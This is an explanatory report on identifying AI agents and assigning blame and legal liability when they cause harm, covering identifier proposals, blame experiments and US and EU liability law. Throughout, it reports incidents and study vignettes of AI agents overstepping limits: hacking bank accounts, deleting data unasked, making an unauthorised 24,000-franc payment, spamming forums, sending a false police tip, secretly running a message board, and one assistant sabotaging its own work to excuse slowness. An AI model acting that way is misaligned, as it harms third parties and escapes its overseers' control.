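An identifier could be much more specific than a company's name. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose one for each "instance", roughly one user's session with an AI system. It would have two parts, one for the system and one for the session, and would link to other information:

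- documentation of the system
- past incidents involving the system
- the identifiers of any instances that created this one, or that it created

For agents that run for a long time, it could also link to incidents involving that particular instance.

In one of their examples, which closely resembles Ines's problem, an agent malfunctions and starts spamming discussion forums. Each forum could block its address, but the agent would carry on elsewhere. If the agent had an identifier, several forums could report the same instance to the company running it, which could shut it down and tell the user. In another example, an agent creates sub-agents to make scam calls, and investigators use the links between their identifiers to trace them back to the original agent.

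Chan and colleagues would also give a fine-tuned model its own system identifier, linked to the original model's. A website could then see which model the fine-tuned one was built from, which Cursor's customers had to discover for themselves with Composer 2. However, the paper leaves open how this would work for models that people run on their own machines.

An attacker could steal an agent's identifier and attach it to a different agent, which could lead to false accusations. Chan and colleagues therefore advise against treating an identifier as conclusive evidence. They recommend only limited experiments, mainly where agents move large sums of money or contact people, and they think websites should still admit agents without identifiers.

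A follow-up paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), separates the identifier from the legal identity behind it. It compares this to a car's number plate, which anyone can read but only a registry can link to a name. A trusted intermediary could hold the name of the agent's user and release it for a good reason, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

The paper also considers certificates of an agent's properties, such as which tools it can use, and gives a discouraging precedent. TRUSTe, later TrustArc, certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One study found the certified sites significantly less trustworthy than sites without a certificate.

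### Acting for somebody else

When an agent logs in with its user's password, the website records the user's name and has no sign that an agent was involved. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and recommends a digital permit, or token, that names both the user and the agent.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes how a user could give an agent an identifier that websites can check. The user logs in to an identity provider, registers the agent there and gives the agent a token authorising particular tasks. The website then checks the token with the provider. The method reuses OAuth, an existing system for giving one service limited access to an account on another.

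If Ines's forum had required such a token, her records would have named the employee and the agent, and shown what the employee had authorised. The authorisation matters when a one-sentence request leads to nine hundred posts.

According to Otsuka and colleagues, OAuth handles a single handover well, but no deployed standard covers a chain in which one agent passes work to another. Each handover should reduce what the next agent may do, but a website at the end of the chain has no common way to check that each one did. They also note that a credential that verifies what an agent is can't guarantee how it will behave.

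### Standards work in late 2026

Web Bot Auth is the more advanced of the two main efforts. In May 2025, Meunier (2025) introduced the first two drafts to the web-protocol group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. ChatGPT agent was signing requests by August. On 1 September 2026, Meunier and Major published the proposal as an official draft of an IETF working group. Its details may change, and it expires in March 2027 unless they renew it.

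A companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (2026), would let an agent's provider publish the agent's purpose and expected rate of requests. A site owner could then compare the expected rate with the actual one.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, it asked for comments on a possible project to apply existing identity standards to agents, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In late October, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a series on the subject.

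NIST has not yet committed itself to a demonstration. Its cybersecurity centre's project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still calls the project "potential" and is collecting comments on a rolling basis. (The "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the page uses in place of "AI".)

Both efforts focus on establishing who an agent is or what it may do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour as less mature.

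### Objections

The most obvious objection is that bad actors will not sign. Meunier and Major accept this and say their protocol is for "honest clients that want to be recognised". An agent can also abandon one web address and start signing with another.

Signatures help a site separate known agents from everyone else, but a missing signature reveals little about a visitor. If 9,000 people and 1,000 agents visit a site and half of the agents sign, only about 5% of the 9,500 unsigned visits come from agents. A site that blocked every unsigned visit would mostly block people. Meunier and Major say that a missing signature is not evidence about the sender. Requiring an identifier makes more sense for a service that agents use through a dedicated channel, or for high-risk actions such as large payments.

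Websites could also use identifiers to exclude competitors' agents. A shop with its own shopping assistant might block a rival's, even if the rival's agent behaved well and the customer had chosen it. Sites can already block agents by IP address, but a reliable identifier makes blocking easier and more precise. If signing its agent's requests causes a company to lose access, it has a good reason to go back to disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser.

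The best reply is to give agents something in return for identifying themselves, and Chan and colleagues suggest letting them skip CAPTCHAs or make more requests than unidentified visitors. This might persuade a small site that wants orderly traffic, but it would do little to stop a dominant shop that gains from excluding agents. Competition rules would have to deal with that, and identifiers might make the discrimination easier to prove.

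How much anonymity users lose depends on what the identifier names. ChatGPT agent's signature reveals almost nothing about the user, who is one of many customers. An identifier that stays the same across websites could work like a tracking cookie, letting sites combine their records to learn what a person reads and buys. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that reduced anonymity could endanger people and discourage whistleblowing. Using a new identifier for each session would limit tracking but make it harder to build an incident history.

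People who run their own agents have less privacy. If they sign with a personal web address, they don't share that signature with other customers, who would make them harder to identify. They may lose access to sites that require a signature if they don't sign. Having an intermediary hold their names would help, provided that it could resist hackers and unjustified government requests.

The last worry is that a few companies will decide which agents can use the web. Meunier works for Cloudflare, which relays traffic between many websites and their visitors, and Major works for Google. Their protocol itself does not require either company's permission. Anyone with a web address can publish a key, and any website can check it.

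But Ines could not tell from a valid signature whether to trust an agent with an unfamiliar address. She would probably rely on somebody's list of approved agents, and whoever kept the list would have much of the power that the protocol avoids giving to anyone. Chan and colleagues warn that people who run their own agents could be locked out or forced to use a large provider. They suggest a possible model in Let's Encrypt, which made it easy to get website security certificates automatically. Websites could still refuse the identifiers that a similar service supplied.

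### Which incidents would identifiers have solved?

Signed requests would have helped most where an agent contacted its target directly and its developer had no wish to hide.

| Incident in 2026 | Would signatures have identified the company? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| False tip to Philadelphia police | Yes, if Anthropic had signed the agent's requests | The model used the police website's own form |
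| Posts on DSE wiki | Probably, for requests that OpenAI's systems had signed | An agent using an outside machine might have had no key |
| Requests through urlquery.net and Arquivo.pt | Probably not | The target saw a request from the go-between |
| Attack on Hugging Face | No | The agents used other people's accounts and machines |
| MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh | Probably not | The operator ran the agent privately and wanted to stay anonymous |

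In the police case, a signature could have let the police trace the tip to Anthropic the same day, if their website had checked for signatures. Instead, they heard from the company a reported 81 days later.

An agent's signature could in principle reach a website through a go-between. Meunier and Major give an example in which a remote browser keeps the agent's signature on a request and adds its own. But for this to have worked with urlquery.net and Arquivo.pt, the agents would have had to sign their requests, and the two services would have had to pass the signatures on.

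In the MJ Rathbun case, a GitHub rule requiring a verified person behind every agent account might have worked better than a signature. GitHub could have kept that person's name private and still acted on a complaint from Shambaugh. But the operator could have registered the agent as a human, so GitHub would also have needed a way to detect undeclared agents.

Many of the incidents of 2026 came from developers' own tests and internal runs, so a rule that required signatures only from commercial agents would have missed the false tip, the wiki posts and the attack on Hugging Face. A rule that covered these incidents would have to make developers sign everything their test systems send to the outside world, including requests from agents they believe can't reach it.

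## How do people divide the blame between agent, user and company?

Ines would probably blame somebody for the flood long before she knew whose agent it was. Psychologists study such judgements by giving participants vignettes, which are short invented stories about a harm, and asking how much each party is to blame. They can change one detail, such as who decided to break the law, and see whether participants assign blame differently.

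The results depend partly on how researchers ask the question. Participants who score each party separately from 0 to 100 can blame everyone heavily. If they have to divide 100% between the parties, any blame they give the AI leaves less for the people, even if they don't think the people are less responsible.

### An agent that chooses its own methods

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments in which British and American participants scored each party separately. In most of the stories, an AI system hacks hundreds of bank accounts after a conversation with a user.

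About 160 people each read one of three versions. In the first, Henry orders the AI to make money by breaking into the accounts. In the second, he asks it only to "generate money quickly", and it decides to hack the bank. In the third, he mentions that he wants funds for a political campaign, and the AI decides on its own to get money to gain influence. A later experiment added the developer to the first two versions.

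| Version of the story | Blame for user | Blame for AI | Blame for developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack | 87 | 47 | |
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 50 | 74 | |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 49 | 73 | |
| User orders the hack, developer had ignored a warning from its tests | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack, developer had tested too little | 36 | 68 | 82 |

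Participants blamed Henry much more than the AI when he ordered the hack (a gap of about 0.96 standard deviations), and blamed the AI more when it chose the method (a gap about half that size).

The AI's autonomy may not explain this result, because the story also changed Henry. He is "a malicious user" who orders a crime in the first version and a man with a harmless request in the second, so his blame could have fallen by 37 points just because he no longer meant any harm. The scores hardly changed between the second and third versions, which are a fairer test because Henry is innocent in both and only the AI's freedom grows.

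The shop employee's request to find out local seed prices resembles the second version. If people judged the flood the same way, they would blame both the agent and the employee, but the agent more.

Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that an AI gave Henry the instruction and he did the hacking. When Henry chose to hack after a vague request for money, he scored 94, compared with 74 for the AI that had made the same choice. When one party ordered the other to hack, Henry scored 87 in either role, while the AI scored 47 for obeying and 57 for giving the order. People seem willing to blame an AI, but less than they would blame a person for the same conduct. Carro and Lagnado cite an earlier experiment by Stuart and Kneer in which a robot also received less blame than a person or a corporation for the same decision.

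### Adding a developer, or splitting the AI in two

Participants blamed the developer heavily when the story included it. Its blame score was 78 when it had released the AI despite finding in tests that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, and 82 when it had not tested the AI enough. Including the developer also seemed to reduce Henry's blame. In the version where the AI chose the method, his score fell from 50 to 36, although the new story added that he had gone shopping and left the AI unsupervised. The AI's score did not change significantly.

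That drop for Henry is only just statistically significant, and it comes from comparing two groups of people recruited separately. The developer was also at fault in both stories, so the experiment can't show how much people would blame a company that had tested carefully.

Henry received even less blame when the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and an "agentic tool" that carried it out, much like the model and scaffold of a real agent. The tool scored 79 and the model 70. Henry scored 28, down from 50 when the AI was a single system, although his actions were the same. Part of the drop may be because the participants were on average about eight years older than those in the earlier experiment, but age alone doesn't easily explain a gap of more than 20 points.

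The result matters for agents like the one on Ines's forum, which had a model, a fine-tuned version, a scaffold and a hosting provider behind it. A company that describes its agent as a chain of components might reduce the blame placed on all the people and companies involved, including itself, although the experiment tested this only for the user.

People who blame the machine don't necessarily excuse its developer. In one story, participants gave the AI a blame rating of 68 and the developer 82. In a survey by Lima and colleagues, respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, and expected developers to pay more. The user seems to be the one who gets less blame when the story includes another party.

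### When the AI can't take a share

Courts can't assign fault to an AI, so any share a juror would give it has to go to someone else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested where that share goes in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* They asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors in two of four cases: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a diet plan that harmed a man with kidney problems, a leaked manuscript, and an AI system that deleted business data. The jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and the company that deployed it.

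About 36% of the jurors gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. They did so more often when the company had helped to cause the harm. The rate was 40% for the manuscript and 37% for the deleted data, compared with 16% for the kidnapping and 10% for the diet. One juror gave the AI 65% of the fault because it had deleted the data without checking with anyone. Another gave it 35%, but pointed out that the AI could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it.

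The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors who had begun with identical answers about the manuscript went in different directions:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, first division | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror, second division | 10% | 55% | 35% | |
| Another juror, second division | 12% | 47% | 41% | |
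| A third juror, second division | 25% | 30% | 45% | |

The juror who ended with 55% for the company gave it the AI's whole share. The one who ended with 47% kept the balance between the other parties and scaled their shares up to fill the gap:

new share = 100 × old share ÷ (100 − AI's share)

For the company, that is 100 × 40 ÷ 85, or about 47%. The third juror moved blame from the company to the victim and the user, which scaling can't explain.

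Nguyen and colleagues call the blame that ends up with victims and users "leakage". How common it is depends on who should take on the AI's share. If the company should take all of it, blame leaked in 71 of 97 verdicts (73%). If everyone's share should rise in proportion, it leaked in only 26 of 95 (27%). People who think a company should answer for its agent as it would for an employee will prefer the higher figure, but the lower one is better evidence that jurors changed their view of the people involved.

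Even the lower figure may include changes that jurors would have made without learning the legal rule. Every juror learned the rule before dividing the blame a second time, so there was no comparison group for estimating how many such changes there were.

In 40 of the 97 verdicts, at least some of the AI's blame went to the victim. The cases were written so that victims were partly at fault. The man who lost his data, for example, had ignored two emails about backups, and jurors gave him 41% of the fault on average. People might also partly blame Ines, because her server didn't limit how many pages a visitor could request.

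Jurors mostly kept to their judgements when they saw who would pay. In a final round, a calculator showed them how their percentages would affect compensation under different rules, some with a sharp cut-off. Their verdicts crossed a cut-off in 10 of 258 cases, compared with 3 of 131 when they had seen only rules without one. One juror lowered a victim's share from 50% to 49%, which qualified him for compensation, and gave the same reasons as before. Across all the rules, verdicts shifted slightly in victims' favour, by about 4 percentage points.

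### Does the nearest person take the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases like that of the Uber safety driver. The nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, while the technology, or the company behind it, escapes blame. The term compares that person to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the people inside.

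Some experiments support the idea. In the version where the AI chose both the goal and the hack, participants gave Henry 49 points of blame even though he had given no instruction. Awad and colleagues (2020) found that when a human and an automated driver shared control of a car and both made mistakes, people blamed the automated driver less. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) reports a related pattern for trust among 219 participants who judged human experts working with AI support. An expert's failure reduced trust in the expert but had no significant effect on trust in the AI. The study did not test whether the two effects differed.

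Other results show that people don't always blame the nearest human most. Henry received far less blame than the developer when the AI chose to hack the bank, even though he had left it running and gone shopping. Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones across the situations they tested.

One likely reason for the difference is that participants reading the bank stories get all the facts at once. The stories open with what "investigations confirmed" and state that the AI acted on its own or that the developer skipped its tests. After a real incident, the account holder's name may come out weeks before anything about the developer's testing. A better test of the crumple zone would present the facts in that order and measure whether participants shift the blame once they learn about the developer.

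Henry is also an ordinary user, whereas the Uber driver's job was to watch the car. People may expect more of someone whose role is to supervise, even when the system gives that person little real chance to step in. Workers whom companies now ask to approve an agent's actions are more like the driver than like Henry.

### Humanlike agents

Nguyen and colleagues found little sign that a humanlike agent attracts more blame because people credit it with intentions. They asked jurors how far the AI systems the jurors used could plan, control themselves, and feel pain or pleasure. The answers correlated only weakly with how much fault jurors gave the AI. The correlations were 0.12 and 0.11, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and both could be due to chance. But the study measured jurors' general beliefs about AI and did not vary how humanlike the AI in the story was.

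Joo (2024), whom Carro and Lagnado cite, found that people who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed it more and held the human less accountable. In customer service, a humanlike design may also protect the company. *When chatbots cause trouble* found that customers were more likely to avoid a brand after a failure by a less humanlike chatbot. A humanlike agent could draw blame towards itself and away from the company that runs it, which would fit both results, though avoiding a brand isn't the same as blaming it. An experiment that measured both blame and avoidance could test this.

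### One company's agent, or everyone's

When one company's agent misbehaves, people may lose trust in other companies' AI too. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) tested a version of this in two experiments with 720 and 684 Americans. Participants read about an assistant that either did its job normally or deliberately downloaded malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely assistants of the same kind were to act immorally.

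Participants rated chatbot assistants in general at 3.9 after reading about the bad chatbot, compared with 2.7 after reading about the ordinary one. A bad human assistant damaged the reputation of human assistants by a similar amount. In the second experiment, the assistant was named Ezal, and every participant rated both AIs in general and humans in general. The bad AI still worsened the rating for AIs, from 2.5 to 3.6, but the bad human made no significant difference to the rating for humans.

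Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard and suggest that people think AIs are much more alike than humans are. They also describe 13 experiments by Longoni and colleagues, with more than 3,000 participants, on mistakes in government welfare programmes. In these experiments, an AI's mistake lowered expectations of other AIs more than a human's mistake lowered expectations of other humans.

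People may also generalize from one algorithm to others when deciding what to use. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a "one bad apple" effect, in which people who had seen one algorithm perform badly became less willing to use unrelated ones.

None of these experiments compares named companies, so they can't show whether the wiki incident hurt OpenAI more than Anthropic or Google. Wang and Laufer (2025) study real crises in *Managing spillover crises in the age of generative AI*. They argue that a crisis spreads when people readily associate another company with the one in trouble and think the problem is typical of the whole group. They report that after a Cruise robotaxi failed to recognise a pedestrian, who was seriously injured, cities negotiating pilot projects with other robotaxi companies temporarily suspended approvals. But this is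 a single case with no comparison group, and the cities may have had other reasons to wait.

Both of their conditions fit the large AI developers, which sell similar products and describe them in similar terms. Some of the resulting distrust may also be reasonable. When models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reached real systems from one contractor's tests, people who learned of one company's incident had good reason to ask about the others. They would have less reason to distrust a developer for an incident caused entirely by a competitor's mistake.

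Blame can also go to the wrong company because people don't know whose model is inside a product. The experiments avoid this problem by telling participants who did what. Nguyen and colleagues also treat the company that deploys an AI and the company that developed its model as a single party, reasoning that contracts usually settle who pays. That makes sense for compensation, but it leaves out cases like Cursor's Composer 2, whose users at first had no reason to blame Moonshot for a fault.

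If users judge a product by the name on it, they will tend to blame Cursor for a flaw that came from Moonshot and may keep trusting other products with the same flaw. Researchers could measure how common this is by asking users of several agents to name the model's developer and divide the blame, then telling them who the developer is and asking them to divide it again.

### Experts and the public

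The bank and jury experiments recruited members of the public, so they don't show whether specialists would judge differently. Scholars who have written on the subject disagree. Porter and colleagues rule out holding an AI system morally responsible. In Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (2021), seven academics, one of them also a judge on California's supreme court, suspected that society would sometimes want to hold artificial agents themselves responsible, and were "not ready to reject this possibility".

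When the specialists called an agent responsible, they meant something different from the jurors who blamed the AI for carelessness. They were thinking of agents that had adapted so much to one person that nobody could trace their behaviour to a designer or an owner, and they compared such agents to corporations and dangerous animals. Their practical suggestions, such as compulsory insurance, would still leave people paying. A specialist and a juror could therefore agree that an agent is responsible but disagree about almost everything that follows from that.

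### How people talked about the incidents of 2026

News reports usually described the agents as the ones acting, but identified them by the company's name. In Stanciuc's headline, OpenAI agents hijack a wiki. Reuters called them "OpenAI's rogue agents" in one line and agents "deployed by OpenAI" in the next. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, blamed the agents for running the message board and OpenAI for having "stayed quiet about it for weeks".

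The word "rogue" suggests that an agent chose its own methods, like the AI in the second bank story, which participants blamed more than the user. However, the wiki incident had no user like Henry. OpenAI both developed and ran the agents, a combination that doesn't appear in the bank stories, so a reader who wanted to blame a person or an organisation could blame only OpenAI.

The Irish Times opinion piece *Humans must always be responsible for AI* (2026) objected to this way of talking and accused the industry of blaming its models for operating within limits that its own staff had set. That criticism fits only some of what the companies wrote. Anthropic and OpenAI at first mostly blamed a badly configured test, which is a human mistake, though Anthropic later called its models' behaviour misaligned.

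The people and companies harmed by the agents also looked for someone behind the agents. Scott Shambaugh appealed to the agent's operator, and Hugging Face went to the police. Hugging Face's chief executive later stressed that OpenAI had meant no harm. Intent also mattered in the bank stories, where people blamed Henry much less when he had not meant to commit a crime.

These parallels are suggestive, but participants who read a few paragraphs about a stranger's loss are not in the position of someone like Shambaugh, and their answers have no consequences for anyone. The mock jurors also decided alone, whereas real jurors hear from lawyers on both sides and deliberate together for hours. Carro and Lagnado warn that their results may not apply outside Britain and the United States.

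Opinion polls reach a wider public but address a different question. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), reporting on a national survey in September, found that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about future AI threatening humans. This is a worry about possible harm, and someone who holds it could still blame the agent or its developer after harm occurs.

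## Whom does the law hold liable, and what must a claimant prove?

Someone suing for compensation has to name a defendant, show that the defendant did something wrong or supplied something defective, and prove that this caused the harm. A survey respondent can blame an agent's developer without evidence for any of this.

Suppose the flood filled the disk of Ines's server and corrupted the files on it, including the forum's posts and her family photographs. Repairs cost her $20,000. Firm A supplied the shop's agent. It wrote the scaffold and used a model that firm B had fine-tuned from firm C's open-weight model. Ines has no contract with any of them, so she must rely on tort law, which covers harm between strangers. Suppose first that everyone involved is in California.

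### Finding someone to sue

An American claimant who does not know the defendant's name can usually sue "John Doe" and ask the court to let her send subpoenas, which are orders to hand over evidence. Ines could subpoena the company that controls the network address in her log, then the customer it names, and so on until she reaches the shop's account.

Courts protect anonymous writers more carefully. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court required a company to try to notify its anonymous critics, and to produce evidence for each part of its claim, before it could unmask them. Many courts now use similar tests. Scott Shambaugh might have had to meet one if he had sued MJ Rathbun's operator over the attack on his character. Ines's claim concerns a damaged server, so a court would probably require less of her.

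A subpoena can produce only existing records, and no hosting provider would have any if the shop ran the model on its own computer. Ines could instead use a fingerprint to identify C's model and sue C straight away. But she would have no evidence that C had done anything wrong, and C could reply that thousands of strangers run its model.

### Was the shop careless?

To win a negligence claim, Ines must show that the shop owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the damage as a result. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to look at how a company chose its vendor, whether it tested and monitored the agent, and how it responded to incidents. It also expects the standard to change quickly, so leaving an agent unsupervised all weekend might seem reasonable now but careless in two years.

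The shop can also be liable without being careless itself. Under respondeat superior, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. This would cover the employee's one-sentence request if typing it was careless. Whether the doctrine could cover the agent's own actions is unsettled. An agency relationship requires both sides to consent, and Gabison and Xian argue that current AI agents can't genuinely do so. Employers also usually aren't liable in this way for independent contractors, whose methods they don't control.

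Frankfurt Kurnit thinks courts will probably ask whether the company authorised what the agent did. Authority can come from instructions and settings, or from the company regularly letting the agent do similar things. A company may also be bound if it leads outsiders to think the agent has authority, or if it knowingly accepts the benefit of an action it had not authorised.

These rules suit disputes over deals better than disputes over damage to a server. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. He had authorised it to approach people but not to make the payment.

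Yao proposes to settle such cases with a rule about employees who stray from their work. An employer remains liable for a small detour but not for a "frolic", where the employee goes off on their own business. If the nine hundred questions were a clumsy way to research seed prices, the shop would remain liable. If the agent had dropped the research and started hacking the forum, more liability would shift to its developer.

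The comparison is loose, because an AI agent has no private business to pursue. It still gives courts the practical question of where the run departed from what the user had asked for. Yao would answer it from the interaction log. If nobody has identified the operator, there is no log to examine and no way to know the agent's instructions.

### Was the agent defective?

Ines may prefer to sue the companies behind the agent, which probably have more money than the shop. According to Gabison and Xian, anyone harmed by a product in the United States can sue anyone in its supply chain, usually without proving carelessness. She could argue that A's design was defective because a safer design, with a cap on requests, was feasible. Her claim would concern the finished agent, so she would not need to know which model it used.

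A might reply that it sold a service. Strict liability (liability without fault) applies to products, and a service provider is normally liable only for negligence. Software resembles both a product and a service, and Gabison and Xian think agents become more like services as they become more autonomous.

Firms B and C supplied components. Under the component parts doctrine, a component's maker is not liable merely because another company built something dangerous with it. The maker is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the maker substantially participated in designing the finished product and that participation made the product defective. C might argue that its model was safe until B trained it on sales conversations, and B might argue that its own model was safe in any scaffold with a cap. If C's original model flooded a test forum in most runs, C would have difficulty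 arguing that it was not defective.

Srinivasan, in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, argues that the doctrine assumes that somebody chose the parts in advance. Some agents now choose other companies' agents to help them as they work. If A's agent had recruited a helper from firm D, a court would have to decide whether A had "assembled" a product containing a part that A had never heard of. A chose to build an agent that picks its own helpers, so a court could treat the lack of limits on which helpers it picks as A's design decision.

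### Did the agent cause the damage?

An American civil court generally needs to find that a fact is more likely true than not. If ten companies are equally likely to be responsible, a claim against any one of them fails, because the probability that it was responsible is only 10%. The odd phrase in the posts made it 61% likely that a particular model was running, which is above the 50% threshold. But courts are often reluctant to decide a case on statistics alone, and showing which model was running doesn't show that its developer was at fault.

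In a negligence case, the harm must also have been foreseeable. Yao points out that neither a developer nor a user can predict the exact steps an agent will take. The legal scholar Lior, whom Yao cites, argues that only the general kind of misbehaviour needs to be foreseeable. Yao accepts that this helps to establish a duty of care but says it does not divide the fault between the parties. After the incidents of 2026, any company will find it harder to argue that an agent's misuse of a website was unforeseeable.

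### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*, 2026).

The law was a precaution, as the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) found no defendant who had succeeded with this defence. It gave a Canadian case as an example of an attempt. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking, and the airline called the chatbot a "separate legal entity". A tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars.

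Technology and business groups feared that AB 316 would also exclude useful evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The final text lets defendants dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that others were at fault. So A could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the flood, or that B's training was to blame. Ines would still have to prove negligence or a defect, because AB 316 removes a defense but doesn't create a new claim.

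Srinivasan objects that when three companies' systems interact, AB 316 does not specify which of them loses the defence. The wording seems broad enough to deny it to the shop and all three firms, since each developed, modified or used the AI. The helper from firm D is a harder case, because it is unclear whether A "used" D's agent if A's own agent had hired it. Either way, A could argue that D was also at fault.

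AB 316 also leaves open how to divide the $20,000. Under California's general rules, Ines could collect the whole repair bill from any defendant the court held liable, and that company could then seek contributions from the others. Many other states limit each defendant's liability to its own share of the fault. In some of them, a jury can assign part of the fault to a person nobody has identified, and the claimant never receives that part of the damages.

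### What courts have decided so far

Most court cases about AI systems so far concern companies whose identity is known. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against Workday, which supplied employers with software for screening them, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling did not establish that Workday was liable.

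*Amazon v. Perplexity* is closer to Ines's situation because it concerns an agent on somebody else's website. Perplexity's agent, Comet, logged in to customers' Amazon accounts, at their request, to shop for them. In March 2026 the court temporarily ordered Perplexity to stop. It found that Perplexity had probably broken computer-access laws because Amazon had not permitted the access, even though the customers had. Perplexity appealed to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. If the ruling stands, a customer's consent will not be enough to let an operator use its agent on a site that has barred the agent.

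*A.F. v. Character Technologies*, a dispute about an AI companion, is more relevant to firms B and C. Yao notes that the claimants also sued Google as the technology provider. That claim resembles one against the supplier of a model inside another company's product, though bringing such a claim doesn't show that it can succeed.

### The new European rules

If Ines and the companies were in the European Union, she might not have to prove that anybody was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud. It covers products marketed after 8 December 2026 (a May 2026 correction changed this from "after 9 December"). Older products stay under rules from 1985, which left it unclear what counted as a product. If C released its model in 2025 and A launched its agent in 2027, different rules could apply to the two firms.

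A directive normally binds private companies only through national laws, and not every country will have one in time. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found late in the summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished putting the directive into national law. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

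The directive limits who can claim and for what. Only human beings can claim, so a company like Hugging Face could not. Ines could recover the cost of restoring her family photographs, unless she had a free backup. If she earns her living from the forum, she can't claim for its posts, because they are professional data. She probably couldn't claim for a server that only stopped responding for a night either, because the directive excludes purely financial loss. She would have to claim for those losses under national negligence law.

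She would not normally have a claim against the shop under the directive either, because it is aimed at those who make and supply products. The European Commission proposed common rules for fault-based claims involving AI but withdrew them in 2025.

### Firms A, B and C under the directive

Firm A is the simplest defendant. As the manufacturer of the finished agent, it is liable for defects in the agent and in the models it chose to put inside it. An agent is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The European Union adds, in the directive's introductory notes, that a manufacturer whose design allows a product to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the resulting harm. A therefore could not excuse the flood by saying it had never programmed the agent to do this.

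B and C are liable as component makers if their models were defective and made the agent defective. Each can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from A's design or from the instructions A gave that company. Their best argument would be the missing cap on requests.

B may also count as the manufacturer of a new product if it "substantially modified" C's model outside C's control. Where product-safety rules set no test of their own, two conditions apply:

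- the change alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original maker's risk assessment did not foresee
- the change creates a new danger, or alters or increases an existing one

Training a cautious model to pester strangers could meet both conditions. B could avoid liability by proving that the damage came from a part of the product that its training had not affected. C could avoid it by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it released the model.

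C's defence may fail if B's changes were within C's control, which can include changes that C authorised. According to the directive's notes, a manufacturer does not consent to an added component merely by making the addition technically possible. But an open-weight licence usually gives permission to modify the model, and courts will have to decide whether that permission is enough to put B's changes within C's control.

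The directive might not apply to C, because it excludes free and open-source software that the developer supplied outside any commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for research would have a good claim to this exemption, but a company that gives its model away to attract paying customers would have a weaker one, because giving a product away can still be a commercial activity. It is also uncertain whether weights released without the training code, or under a restrictive licence, count as open source. If C is exempt, a company that builds C's model into a commercial product can still be liable for the model's defects.

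If the shop had downloaded a university's model and written its own scaffold, Ines could probably claim against the shop. Under the directive, anyone who develops a product for their own use is its manufacturer, and the shop would have used the agent in its business. The directive is less certain to cover agents in a developer's internal tests, because it exempts a manufacturer that neither marketed the product nor put it into service. A court would have to decide whether a test that reached a European server counted as commercial use in the EU.

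### Evidence in a European court

Ines must still prove that the agent was defective and caused her loss, but the directive makes this easier. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be proportionate and may protect trade secrets. It can require a company to organise technical records so that outsiders can understand them.

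The court presumes that the agent was defective if A fails to disclose the evidence, if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. If Ines establishes a defect and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

A further presumption applies in technically complex cases. If proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, Ines only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. She would not have to explain how the model works. A could still try to rebut the presumption. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for "excessive difficulties", so the same evidence might succeed in one country and fail in another.

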